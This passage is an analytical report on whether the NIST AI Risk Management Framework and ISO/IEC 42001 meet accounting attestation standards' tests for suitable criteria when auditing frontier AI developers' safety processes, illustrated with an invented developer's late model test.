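# Whether the NIST AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001 Could Serve as Criteria for Attesting AI Safety Processes

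## What makes criteria suitable for an attestation

In an attestation engagement, an independent professional gathers evidence about something another party is responsible for and reports a conclusion on it. Accountants do most of this work, attesting to sustainability reports, the security of online services and companies' controls over their own bookkeeping. The audit of financial statements is closely related. In each case, the professional compares what the company did with a set of benchmarks, called criteria. Professional standards forbid the engagement if no suitable criteria exist.

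US companies have such criteria for controls over financial reporting, and most use the COSO framework, a guide to internal control that dates from 1992. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, would need something similar before an accountant could sign an opinion on their safety processes. Two natural candidates are the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and reviews an organisation uses to pursue its objectives for AI. Whether either document could serve depends on what attestation standards mean by "suitable", which is narrower than the everyday meaning.

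### The parties and the level of assurance

The general international standard for this work is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Under it, every engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the subject matter, meaning whatever is being examined. The practitioner is the independent professional who performs the engagement and signs the report. The intended users are the people who will rely on the report, such as a regulator, an insurer, a large customer or the public.

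*AT Section 101, Attest Engagements*, an older American standard, sets out the same arrangement and contains the most quoted test of suitable criteria. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US profession's own body, wrote it, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, adopted it in 2003. Under AT section 101, the practitioner may not take on the role of the responsible party, and the responsible party may not base its claims solely on the practitioner's procedures. A developer therefore cannot hire an accounting firm to find out whether its safety processes work and then present the firm's answer as its own. The developer must first evaluate itself, and ordinarily it puts the result in a written assertion, which the practitioner then tests. Someone other than the developer may commission the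 work, provided the practitioner gets evidence that the developer is responsible for the processes.

Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, as the IAASB defines it, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion that states directly whether the processes met the criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. American standards call reasonable assurance work an "examination" and limited assurance work a "review." American practitioners may also perform agreed-upon procedures, which the IAASB does not count as assurance. In these, they carry out specified steps and report what they found without giving an opinion.

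### The safety processes, and an invented developer

At a frontier developer, the subject matter would be the processes the company uses to find and limit severe risks from its models. Six of these processes matter most for an attestation.

- **Dangerous-capability tests.** Experiments that measure whether a model could give real help with, for example, making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks.
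- **Risk thresholds.** Levels of capability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must add protections or stop.
- **Safeguards.** Measures that keep a capable model from doing harm in use, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs and watching accounts for misuse.
- **Security of model weights.** Protection of the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the files has the model, without the developer's safeguards around it.
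- **Decisions on internal use and release.** Who approves a model for the company's own staff, who approves it for customers, and on what evidence.
- **Incident response.** How the company notices, records, reports and repairs a failure.

Criteria have to work for both the recorded and the judgement-based parts of an AI safety process. Some parts leave hard records, such as logs of when a test ran and who had access to a model on a given day. Others depend almost entirely on judgement, such as deciding whether safeguards are strong enough for a model that has crossed a threshold.

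The example developer is an invented company with a safety framework, which is a frontier developer's published policy for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. In the framework, the company promises to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before anyone uses it, inside or outside the company. In one year the example developer built ten models, and it used one of them internally for three weeks before testing it.

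A practitioner could establish those facts from access logs and test records and report them as findings from agreed-upon procedures. Giving an opinion is harder. One departure among ten models might be judged a lapse in a decent record, or a failure of the one commitment that mattered, since a dangerous model can do its damage in three weeks of internal use. The practitioner cannot decide between these judgments from the logs alone and needs criteria that would lead every practitioner who applies them to much the same conclusion.

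### The four attributes

Under paragraph .23 of the PCAOB's standard, a practitioner may perform an engagement only if they have reason to believe that the subject matter can be evaluated against criteria that are suitable and available to users. Paragraph .24 lists four attributes, all of which criteria must have to be suitable.

*Objectivity* means freedom from bias. A company that writes its own benchmarks can bias them through its choice of what to promise, even if everything it says is true. If the example developer had promised a test only before public release, its three weeks of untested internal use would have broken no promise, and a report against that benchmark would have listed no failures.

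*Measurability* means that the criteria permit "reasonably consistent measurements, qualitative or quantitative". The test in paragraph .29 is whether competent people using the same criterion would ordinarily obtain materially similar results. If criteria are too subjective or vague for that, practitioners should not perform the engagement. The example developer's promise is fairly measurable, because practitioners can check "before any use" by comparing dates. But they could disagree about what counts as a "new model". One might count only the ten models that the company trained from scratch, while another might add every retrained variant and get a much longer list with more exceptions. A promise of "appropriate testing at suitable intervals" would be far less measurable, since two competent people could read the same logs and reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

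The bar on vagueness leaves room for judgement. According to the same paragraph, practitioners will not always reach the same conclusion, because these evaluations often require considerable professional judgement. Paragraph .30 also allows for the nature of the subject matter, since reasonable estimates vary more for forecasts than for the past returns of an investment portfolio. An assessment of what a model might enable an attacker to do next year is more like a forecast, so a criterion for it could allow more variation than a criterion for the date of a test, although the standard does not specify how much is too much.

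*Completeness* means that the criteria omit no relevant factor that would alter a conclusion about the subject matter. A simple checklist probably fails on this attribute more easily than on any other. Suppose a criterion required only that a developer test a model for dangerous capabilities before use. The developer could meet it by asking the model a handful of easy questions. The quality of the test would alter a conclusion about the process, so criteria that specify only its timing, however precisely, are incomplete.

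Criteria have *relevance* if they bear on the subject matter of the attestation. Benchmarks for the fairness of automated loan decisions may be objective, measurable and complete for their own purpose, but they have no bearing on whether thieves could copy a developer's model weights.

The standard requires criteria to be both measurable and complete, but improving one attribute can weaken the other. The easiest way to make criteria measurable is to limit them to what the logs show, which can leave them incomplete. Broad terms such as "adequate" and "effective" are the easiest way to fill the gaps, but people interpret them differently. Anyone drafting criteria for safety processes will face this trade-off in nearly every line.

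A company also cannot get around vague criteria by buying a review, which is cheaper than an examination and gives a milder statement than a full opinion. Under paragraph .32, if competent people could not reach materially similar evaluations using the criteria, a review is as inappropriate as an examination. The IAASB has a parallel rule for the subject matter, which is unfit for both limited and reasonable assurance if it cannot be evaluated consistently. The IAASB also bars a practitioner from switching to limited assurance because the evidence for reasonable assurance fell short. A lower level of assurance requires less evidence-gathering, but the criteria must be just as firm.

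### Who wrote the criteria, and who can read them

Under paragraph .25 of the PCAOB's standard, practitioners should ordinarily treat criteria as suitable if a group of experts developed them through due process, which includes exposing a draft for public comment. Criteria from a body that the AICPA's governing council has designated are suitable by definition.

The first of these is a presumption, and the word "ordinarily" means it can be rebutted. A committee of experts can consult widely and still produce a text too vague for two practitioners to apply consistently, particularly if the committee intended it as advice and not for use in an audit. Paragraph .29 contains no exemption for such a text. A practitioner can therefore start by presuming that a document developed through due process is suitable, but due process is weak evidence of measurability. The IAASB's version states the limits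 of the presumption more explicitly. Criteria from recognised expert bodies with a transparent due process are presumed suitable only "in the absence of indications to the contrary" and only if they are relevant to what the intended users need to know.

One small piece of evidence for this is a mapping of NIST's Privacy Framework onto the AICPA's own criteria for data controls. In the catalogue entry (NIST, 2023), the contributors who made the mapping say one purpose was to help auditors evaluate whether the framework "may be considered suitable criteria". They evidently thought an auditor would still have to check whether a NIST framework was suitable.

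Criteria that a company, a client or an industry association wrote without due process are not presumed suitable, so the practitioner has to evaluate them against the four attributes. The example developer's safety framework is in this category. The standards do not prevent its use, because the responsible party or the client selects the criteria, and several different sets may be suitable for one subject matter. The PCAOB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the complaints it resolves and another by repeat purchases within three months.

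A practitioner could therefore, in principle, give an opinion that a developer kept to its own framework if the promises are precise enough, but that doesn't establish how useful the opinion would be. The IAASB treats purpose-made criteria as unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads its users, and considers it desirable for the users or the client to acknowledge that such criteria are fit for their purposes. Before accepting the work, a practitioner may consider, among other things, who chose the criteria and how much room the choice left for bias. A developer would find a thin framework easier to comply with than a demanding one, and a reader comparing two clean reports would not see the difference without reading both frameworks closely.

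The report's intended users must have access to the criteria. Under paragraphs .33 and .34, criteria may be published, included in the company's statement or the practitioner's report, or generally understood, as with a distance in feet. If only certain parties can see the criteria, the practitioner must restrict the report to those parties. Some AI safety criteria are sensitive because a precise description of a dangerous-capability test or a weight-security requirement may help an attacker. A developer that published general promises but kept the exact thresholds confidential could still obtain an attestation against the confidential thresholds, but the report could not be made public.

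### The international test and the current American one

The IAASB uses five characteristics where the American text has four attributes. Most of them correspond.

| PCAOB, AT section 101 | IAASB, ISAE 3000 (Revised) |
|---|---|
| Objectivity: freedom from bias | Neutrality: the resulting information is free from bias, as appropriate in the circumstances |
| Measurability: competent people obtain materially similar results | Reliability: different practitioners evaluate reasonably consistently in similar circumstances |
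| Completeness: no omission of factors that would alter a conclusion | Completeness: no omission of factors that could affect users' decisions |
| Relevance: a bearing on the subject matter | Relevance: the resulting information helps users to decide |
| No counterpart | Understandability: users can understand the resulting information |

The international wording puts more emphasis on the report's users. Completeness and relevance both depend on the decisions those users will make, so the same criteria could be complete for an insurer concerned about stolen model weights and incomplete for a regulator concerned about weapons. The IAASB itself notes that criteria may suit one set of circumstances and not another. Understandability is especially important for frontier AI, because few readers could interpret a raw score on a virology test. Both texts reject vague criteria, but the international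 one is blunter, stating that vague descriptions of expectations "do not constitute suitable criteria".

An engagement at a frontier developer in the United States would probably fall under neither text. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), which is affiliated with the AICPA, told the PCAOB that practitioners typically use its attestation standards only where a regulator or similar body requires them, whereas reports under the AICPA's standards serve a broad range of users. The AICPA replaced its own copy of AT section 101 with new sections, prefixed "AT-C", for reports dated from May 1, 2017, and based the main ones on ISAE 3000 (Journal of Accountancy, 2016). The new sections kept the four attributes. Secureframe, a vendor of compliance software, lists them as relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness, with definitions close to the old ones, and the accounting firm Linford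 & Co lists the same four. A practitioner who applied the wording of AT section 101 to AI criteria today would therefore be applying substantially the same test as the AICPA's current one.

In February 2026 the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board released for comment a revision of AT-C section 105, which covers the concepts common to all attestation engagements, along with revised sections on examinations and reviews and two new sections on sustainability information. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), the board acted because companies were seeking assurance on a wider range of subjects and practitioners were borrowing rules from other standards. Comments closed on June 30, and the AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) records 23 responses. In its response, the GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress,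 supported the general approach. It also found that a footnote in the draft of section 105 refers to paragraphs that are supposed to restrict a report when only specified parties can see the criteria, but those paragraphs contain no such requirement. If the board issues the revision as final, it will apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029, so the present standards will probably govern any attestation of AI safety processes that begins before then.

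### How COSO met the test

Criteria for a subject almost as diffuse as safety have met this test before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of US public companies to report each year on their internal control over financial reporting, and their auditors to attest to that report. The first rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to implement the Act defined internal control by reference to an auditing standard, AU section 319, but contained no benchmark for deciding whether control was effective.

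The SEC's final release, number 33-8238, printed in the Federal Register (2003), records commenters' complaint that the auditing standard gave managers no criteria for judging whether their controls were effective. One commenter thought companies could not implement the rules effectively without such criteria. Everyone who answered the SEC's question about criteria wanted them, mainly so that investors could compare companies. Some asked the SEC to adopt the COSO framework or at least acknowledge it as suitable. Others preferred a general requirement for criteria from a group that follows due process.

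The SEC requires managers to base their evaluation on "a suitable, recognized control framework" from a body that followed "due-process procedures, including the broad distribution of the framework for public comment". The release repeats the four attributes almost word for word, citing paragraph .24 of AT section 101 in a footnote. A framework must be free from bias, permit reasonably consistent measurement of a company's internal control, omit no factor that would alter the conclusion, and be relevant to control over financial reporting. The SEC found that COSO met these conditions but did not make it compulsory. It named a Canadian guide and the British Turnbull Report as other suitable frameworks, and allowed for new ones. Each company must state which framework it used.

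COSO is the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private commission on fraudulent financial reporting sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. In 1987 the commission urged its sponsors to combine the scattered ideas about internal control into a common reference point, and the committee published the result in 1992. That document defined internal control as a process, carried out by a company's board, managers and staff, that gives reasonable assurance of meeting objectives in operations, financial reporting and compliance with the law. The five components of the process are the control environment (oversight and conduct at the top of the company), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. The 2013 revision has 17 principles. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security,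 Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) reproduces the twelfth, which is that the company deploys control activities through policies that establish what it expects and procedures that put those policies into action. The principles come with "points of focus", characteristics that help people apply a principle but don't form a checklist.

The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) acknowledges in a footnote that under both COSO and the Turnbull Report, the effectiveness of internal control is "a subjective judgment" about the five components. The SEC had nonetheless found that COSO permits reasonably consistent measurement. As the SEC has applied the requirement, criteria can evidently be measurable even if they rely on abstract principles and a fair amount of judgment, at least where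 accounting rules define what a correct financial statement looks like.

Other parts of the SEC's rules supplemented COSO. In the Federal Register release, the SEC limited the subject matter to the part of COSO that concerns financial reporting, although some commenters wanted a definition broad enough to cover corporate governance and enterprise-wide risk management. One of its reasons was that independent accountants had not traditionally attested to controls outside financial reporting. The SEC also set a threshold under which a single material weakness, the most serious class of deficiency, bars managers from calling their controls effective. It required evidence both that a control was well designed and that it operated, and questioning staff was generally not enough on its own. The example developer's testing rule, for instance, looks sound in design but failed once in operation, and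 a practitioner could not have determined from COSO alone how much that failure counts.

The AICPA has already extended COSO beyond finance. Its trust services criteria, which practitioners use to report on information systems, adopt COSO's 17 principles and add requirements on system access, operation and changes, and on reducing risks from disruptions and suppliers. In a letter to the SEC, the AICPA (2022) said it developed the criteria by studying existing security frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO, holding focus groups with investors, companies and security experts, and releasing drafts for public comment. The committee responsible is a designated body, so the criteria are suitable by definition. They could plausibly support an opinion on one of the six safety processes, the security of model weights, but their five categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality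 and privacy) do not cover whether a model is dangerous.

If only one part of a subject has suitable criteria, the IAASB's standard allows a practitioner to attest to that part alone, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. The practitioner should also consider whether the company is leaving out more significant matters with less favourable results. This concern applies to the example developer, which could obtain a clean and accurate report on the security of its weights for the same year in which its staff worked with an untested model for three weeks.

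## The text of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework against the four attributes

In 2020 Congress directed NIST to produce a voluntary resource to help organisations manage the risks of AI. NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023, a 42-page guide for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI systems. No body certifies organisations against it, as Dhiman (2026) notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act. A practitioner who adopted the AI RMF as criteria would be judging organisations against a document written to advise their managers.

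### Functions, subcategories and profiles

Part 1 of the document explains what NIST means by risk and describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, one of which is safety. Part 2 contains the "Core", where a practitioner would look for criteria. The Core has four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | What it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
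|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles, training and culture across the organisation | 6 | 19 |
| Map | A system's purpose and setting, and whom it could harm or benefit | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests, metrics and monitoring | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decisions and responses based on the results | 4 | 13 |

Each subcategory describes a desirable outcome, usually in a sentence or two. Under GOVERN 1.6, for example, the organisation has mechanisms to inventory its AI systems. NIST cautions that the actions in the Core are not a checklist, and it lets organisations choose the subcategories that suit their needs and resources.

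NIST gives more detailed advice in the Playbook, an online companion that lists suggested actions for achieving the outcomes. It is also voluntary, and users can take from it what they like. Organisations can adapt the Core to a particular setting by writing a profile, for instance for hiring software or for large language models in any industry. A company can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then plan how to close the gap.

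The existing profile closest to frontier developers' work is the Generative AI Profile, which NIST released on July 26, 2024. By Dhiman's count, it identifies twelve risk areas and proposes more than 200 actions, mapped to the four functions. One of the twelve is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which version 1.0 of the framework does not mention. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* also announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

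The framework is under revision. On July 23, 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's online edition of the *Executive Summary* reports this instruction, and in August 2026 it carried a notice that a revised version was in progress. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". At the end of that month, NIST's topic page, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework under its old name. The revised text does not appear to have come out by early December, so a practitioner today would be working with version 1.0. Because NIST numbers its versions and logs the changes, the practitioner could tell readers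 exactly which text they had applied.

### The AICPA's position

In March 2025, the AICPA (2025) wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy about how accountants could provide assurance over AI, as the White House was gathering ideas for the Action Plan. The AICPA wrote that practitioners "may look to" the AI RMF, future NIST frameworks or widely accepted international ones when identifying suitable criteria. Before using any of these frameworks, a practitioner must evaluate whether it has the four attributes of suitable criteria, which are listed in the letter.

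The AICPA did not carry out that evaluation. It added only that the four attributes are important when developing any framework for assessing an organisation's work on AI. The letter lets practitioners consider the AI RMF but does not endorse it. Each practitioner has to do the evaluation before accepting an engagement.

### Objectivity

To develop version 1.0, NIST issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and met with many small groups. Attestation standards presume that criteria developed through due process are suitable, so a practitioner could reasonably start with that presumption about the framework.

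The Action Plan's instruction is hard to square with this, because the White House chose the topics for removal without any public comment on the framework itself. Removing them would probably do little damage to the framework's use in attesting safety processes, though. The text names diversity, equity and inclusion but not the other two topics, misinformation and climate change, although MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental impact of training models, is an obvious candidate for deletion. None of the six safety processes depends on this material. One minor hazard is that deleting all of GOVERN 3, the category on workforce diversity, would also remove GOVERN 3.2, which covers roles and responsibilities for overseeing AI systems and does matter for safety.

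The more important question about the revision is whether NIST exposes the new text for public comment. If it does, practitioners can extend the presumption to that text. Otherwise, practitioners would have to establish the text's objectivity themselves, and users of a report might wonder what another administration could remove.

The freedom to select subcategories is a larger threat to objectivity. The example developer could leave out every subcategory on testing, apply the rest conscientiously, and still describe itself as a user of the AI RMF. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, an audit software company, calls the process of settling which criteria apply to a system "scope negotiation." In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, she says that this starts with the vendor considering its own risks and what it wants to guard against. That is sensible for planning, but it gives the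 responsible party influence over the benchmarks. A practitioner could prevent this by insisting on all 72 subcategories, or on a fixed selection published by someone other than the developer. Version 1.0 is probably objective enough if a practitioner applies all of it, but probably not if the developer chooses which subcategories to apply.

### Measurability

Many subcategories are easy to check, because about half call for the organisation to document something. Under MEASURE 2.1, for example, it documents its test sets, metrics and details of its testing tools. Two practitioners checking the same files would rarely disagree about whether those documents existed.

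However, they might not learn much from the exercise. MEASURE 2.7 calls for the organisation to evaluate and document the security and resilience of its AI system, but sets no level of security. A developer could find that its model weights were badly protected, document this accurately, and still satisfy MEASURE 2.7, read literally.

MANAGE 1.1 has a similar weakness. It calls for a determination of whether a system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed", but it does not specify who decides, on what evidence, or which findings should lead to a refusal. Suppose a team leader at the example developer approved internal use of the untested model in a one-line message. One practitioner might accept the message as a determination, while another might reject it because GOVERN 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about risk. However, GOVERN 2.3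 does not require them to make each decision themselves.

MEASURE 2.6 is more demanding. It calls for the organisation to evaluate the system regularly for safety risks and to show that any system "to be deployed" is safe. It also requires that the "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", meaning that the risk remaining after safeguards is no greater than the organisation is prepared to bear. This requirement concerns results, and it comes closest to what the public would want to know.

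The difficulty is that each organisation sets its own risk tolerance. NIST states that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its tolerance, and under GOVERN 1.3 it uses that tolerance to decide how much risk management it needs. The term "risk tolerance" appears in five of the 72 subcategories. NIST says organisations should follow their sector's guidelines if any exist and otherwise define a "reasonable" tolerance, but it does not explain what "reasonable" means. Of two developers with identical models, tests and safeguards, the one that accepts more risk could therefore pass MEASURE 2.6 while the other fails.

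A criterion can be measurable even if the developer chooses its own risk tolerance. If the developer wrote down a precise limit, different practitioners could compare the evidence with it and reach the same conclusion, although their reports would be only as useful as the limit. The criterion is not measurable if the stated tolerance is vague, or if nobody has a dependable way to compare a model's risk with it. Both problems are likely at a frontier developer. NIST lists the lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" among the challenges of AI risk management, and it leaves the choice of metrics and threshold values to human judgement.

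### Two practitioners and one late test

Suppose the example developer tested the model only after its staff had used it for three weeks, and found nothing alarming. Suppose also that the developer had documented its risk tolerance as "no significant risk of severe harm", which is plausible wording for a company policy. Two competent practitioners now apply MEASURE 2.6.

One practitioner concludes that the developer met MEASURE 2.6. She reads a system "to be deployed" as one that will go to customers, since NIST describes deployment tasks as getting a system into production. The developer tested all ten models before any customer used them, and the results were within its tolerance. She agrees that the developer broke a promise in its safety framework, but MEASURE 2.6 does not cover that promise.

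Her colleague concludes that the developer did not meet it. NIST lists piloting as a deployment task and defines end users as people or groups who use a system for specific purposes. The company's staff fit that description, so in his view deployment began on the first day of internal use. For three weeks nobody had demonstrated that the model was safe. The developer was lucky that the final result was good, because it could not have known that when it gave its staff access.

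Both positions are defensible. The practitioners agree on every fact but differ over what the criterion requires, so collecting more evidence would not bring them closer. Attestation standards allow for professional judgement in weighing evidence, but here two competent people applied the same criterion to the same records and reached results that are not materially similar.

The developer could have settled the disagreement in advance through its documented risk tolerance. If the document had allowed staff to use an untested model for up to thirty days, the stricter practitioner would have had little ground to object, while a ban on any such use would have made the more lenient practitioner's position hard to maintain. The wording chosen by the company under examination would have determined the conclusion, even though the conduct and the danger would have been the same in both cases.

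General wording alone may not disqualify the AI RMF, since the SEC accepted COSO despite its abstract language. But companies that use COSO have accounting rules and the SEC's threshold as outside reference points, and the AI RMF has none for severe risks. NIST nearly concedes this problem when it writes that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts while challenges in specifying risk tolerances remain unresolved.

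NIST's 2023 slides on the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* offer a little evidence on the other side, because their description of the framework includes the word "Measurable". The line above it reads "Flexibly applied". An organisation can measure its own progress with a flexible tool, but an attestation requires different outside assessors to get consistent results from it.

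NIST's later work on testing seems to favour flexibility too. In August 2026 it released a draft method for evaluating AI systems, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, with comments open until October 6. According to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the method helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Customised tests may well reveal more about a particular system, but they would also make it harder for a reader to compare two developers' results.

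Version 1.0 as a whole therefore fails on measurability. A practitioner could give a sound opinion on the subcategories that only require documents, but readers would learn very little about safety from the report.

### Completeness

Completeness depends on what the report's users need. Someone deciding whether to rely on a frontier developer would want to know about all six safety processes. The Core addresses each of them, but mostly in general terms.

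| Safety process | Nearest text in the AI RMF | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | MEASURE 2.6 covers evaluation for safety risks; MAP 5.1 covers the likelihood and size of impacts. No dangerous capability is named and no quality of test is set | Partly covered |
| Risk thresholds | MAP 1.5 requires a documented tolerance, but no capability levels fixed in advance and no set response to crossing one | Partly covered |
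| Safeguards | MEASURE 1.2 covers regular assessment of existing controls; MANAGE 2.4 covers switching off a system that misbehaves. No required strength | Partly covered |
| Security of model weights | MEASURE 2.7 covers evaluation of security in general. No mention of weights | Partly covered |
| Decisions on release | MANAGE 1.1 requires a decision; GOVERN 2.3 makes executives responsible for risk decisions | Partly covered |
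| Decisions on internal use | No separate decision before the developer's own staff use a model | Absent |
| Incident response | MANAGE 4.3 covers tracking, response, recovery and communication; GOVERN 4.3 covers identification and sharing of information | Covered in outline |

The missing decision on internal use matters most for the example developer because its only lapse occurred during internal use. The stricter practitioner read "deployment" in the AI RMF broadly enough to include internal use, but criteria are not complete if they cover an important factor under only one of two reasonable readings.

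Test quality is another serious gap. Under MEASURE 2.13, the organisation evaluates how effective its tests and metrics are, and under MEASURE 1.3 it involves internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, "and/or" independent assessors. These checks would catch some weak tests, but a developer could comply with both without ever making a determined attempt to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities. The 2024 profile adds weapons to the list of risks, and a practitioner who used it alongside the Core would have better grounds for expecting a relevant test, although the profile's actions are only suggestions.

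The AI RMF's examples of common security concerns include the theft of models "through AI system endpoints", meaning the interfaces through which people use a system. The greater worry at a frontier developer is that an intruder or employee will copy the weights directly from the company's computers. The AI RMF covers this only in its general language on preventing unauthorised access. It refers readers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so a practitioner would probably have to take the detailed criteria from there or from the AICPA's trust services criteria.

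The document's strongest safety statement is in Part 1, outside the Core. NIST writes that where a system presents unacceptable risks, such as "where catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage them. A practitioner could try to use this as the missing threshold, since it contains an instruction to stop and MANAGE 1.1 does not. But NIST does not define a catastrophic risk or explain how likely one must be before it counts as "present", and every sufficiently capable model carries some chance of severe misuse. The passage might halt all frontier development if read literally, or never apply if read generously.

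NIST has recently begun to fill some of these gaps in separate documents. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists new incident readiness resources for model developers as an area for future work, so NIST evidently does not consider existing guidance sufficient. ("SI" is the federal government's new term for AI.) Later that month, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where uplift means the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. Future criteria could draw on all of these documents, but a report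 that cited only the AI RMF would not include them.

The AI RMF also lacks a rule for combining results. If a developer achieves 70 of the outcomes and misses two, the text gives the practitioner no basis for deciding whether the processes as a whole met the criteria. The Core gives MEASURE 2.6 no more weight than, for example, the outcome on the environmental impact of training.

### Relevance

NIST intended the AI RMF for organisations of every size and sector and for any AI technology. It is still relevant to frontier developers, who need testing, oversight and incident response as other organisations do. One of the framework's appendices also discusses the difficulty of predicting how large pre-trained models will fail.

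The framework's breadth brings in much material with little bearing on severe risks. MAP 1.4 concerns a system's business value, and MEASURE 2.11 concerns fairness and bias. These may be worth examining for other reasons, but examining them would take up a practitioner's time and could obscure a serious safety failure in a long list of successes. Someone would have to leave them out, which again raises the problem of who makes the selection.

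Richard Jackson, who leads AI assurance globally at the accounting firm EY, describes the same limitation in the Journal of Accountancy's article. He says auditors look to the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 but need to supplement them, because a company that books holidays with AI can tolerate far more error than a hospital that performs heart surgery with it. Which parts of a framework are important also depends on the use. Jackson was discussing businesses in general, but his point applies more strongly to a company whose worst failures could harm people who have never used its products.

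In at least one place, NIST's general advice could mislead a frontier developer. NIST suggests that systems may need less initial attention if they interact only with other computer systems and their training data is not sensitive. This is a reasonable way to save effort on ordinary software. But a frontier developer might have an AI agent write and run code on its internal network with hardly any human contact, and the agent could do great damage there. NIST does add that systems without human users can have safety implications and need regular assessment. The advice still depends on contact with people and personal data being a good first indicator of danger, which is much less true of frontier models. Dhiman finds a "widening gap" between all three instruments he compares and general-purpose and agentic AI.

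The general aim of Version 1.0 is therefore relevant, but many of its subcategories do not concern the six processes, and those that do are rarely specific to them.

### What a profile could contribute

The best argument for the AI RMF is that NIST meant the Core to be used with profiles, which apply it to a particular setting and take account of that setting's requirements and risk tolerance. NIST expects regulators, industries and professional bodies to influence tolerances, and says that once a tolerance exists, organisations can use the AI RMF to manage risks and document how they do so. A profile for frontier developers could set the same tolerances for all of them and turn each relevant outcome into a statement that a practitioner can test.

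For MEASURE 2.6, such a statement might read: "Before anyone outside the testing team uses a new model, the developer completes every test on list A, and no result exceeds level B. A retrained model is new if the retraining used more than C per cent of the computing power of the original training." Under this wording, if no result exceeded level B, both practitioners would report that the example developer complied for nine models and failed for one. They could still disagree about how much that failure should affect their opinion.

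A frontier profile could usefully draw on the AI RMF, much as the AICPA's trust services criteria drew on COSO. The inventory under GOVERN 1.6 would give a practitioner a list of models, which they would need to check whether the developer had tested all of them. GOVERN 2.3 would establish who is responsible for a decision, and MEASURE 1.3 would bring in assessors from outside the development team. The profile could also use the AI RMF's vocabulary, which many companies already know.

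Yet almost everything that led the two practitioners to agree came from the profile. The AI RMF supplied only the idea that a developer should test for safety and compare the result with a limit. The profile had to specify when to test, what "use" and "new model" mean, which tests to run and what the limit is. It would need to add similar detail for weight security and safeguards, and the entire requirement on internal use. Incident response would need the least new text, although the profile would still have to set deadlines and define a reportable incident.

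The profile would also need due process of its own. The people who commented on NIST's drafts in 2021 and 2022 gave no opinion on levels A, B and C, so the openness of that process is no reason to presume those levels suitable. A developer that wrote its own profile, as NIST allows, would be in much the same position as one that relied on its own safety framework.

NIST may not be the obvious body to write such a profile. It set out to make the framework "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", and its profiles have so far followed that approach. The 2024 profile proposes actions, and NIST describes the planned one for critical infrastructure as a guide to practices that operators should consider. Supkis Cheek expects that if the United States does not produce its own standards soon, narrow criteria for particular industries or technologies will become best practice. A frontier profile precise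 enough for an attestation would be closer to those criteria than to anything NIST has published under the AI RMF's name, and would in substance be a new set of criteria arranged under the AI RMF's headings.

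## The text of ISO/IEC 42001 against the four attributes

ISO/IEC 42001 has a clear advantage over the AI RMF as a benchmark for auditors because it consists of requirements. An organisation that claims conformity has to show that it does what the standard says it "shall" do, whereas NIST invites organisations to pick the outcomes that suit them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) is an identical national edition.

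The introduction states that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes". Organisations are supposed to take the details from other standards, generally accepted frameworks and their own experience. A practitioner judging a frontier developer's safety processes would therefore have to find out how much the requirements specify on their own.

### How the standard works

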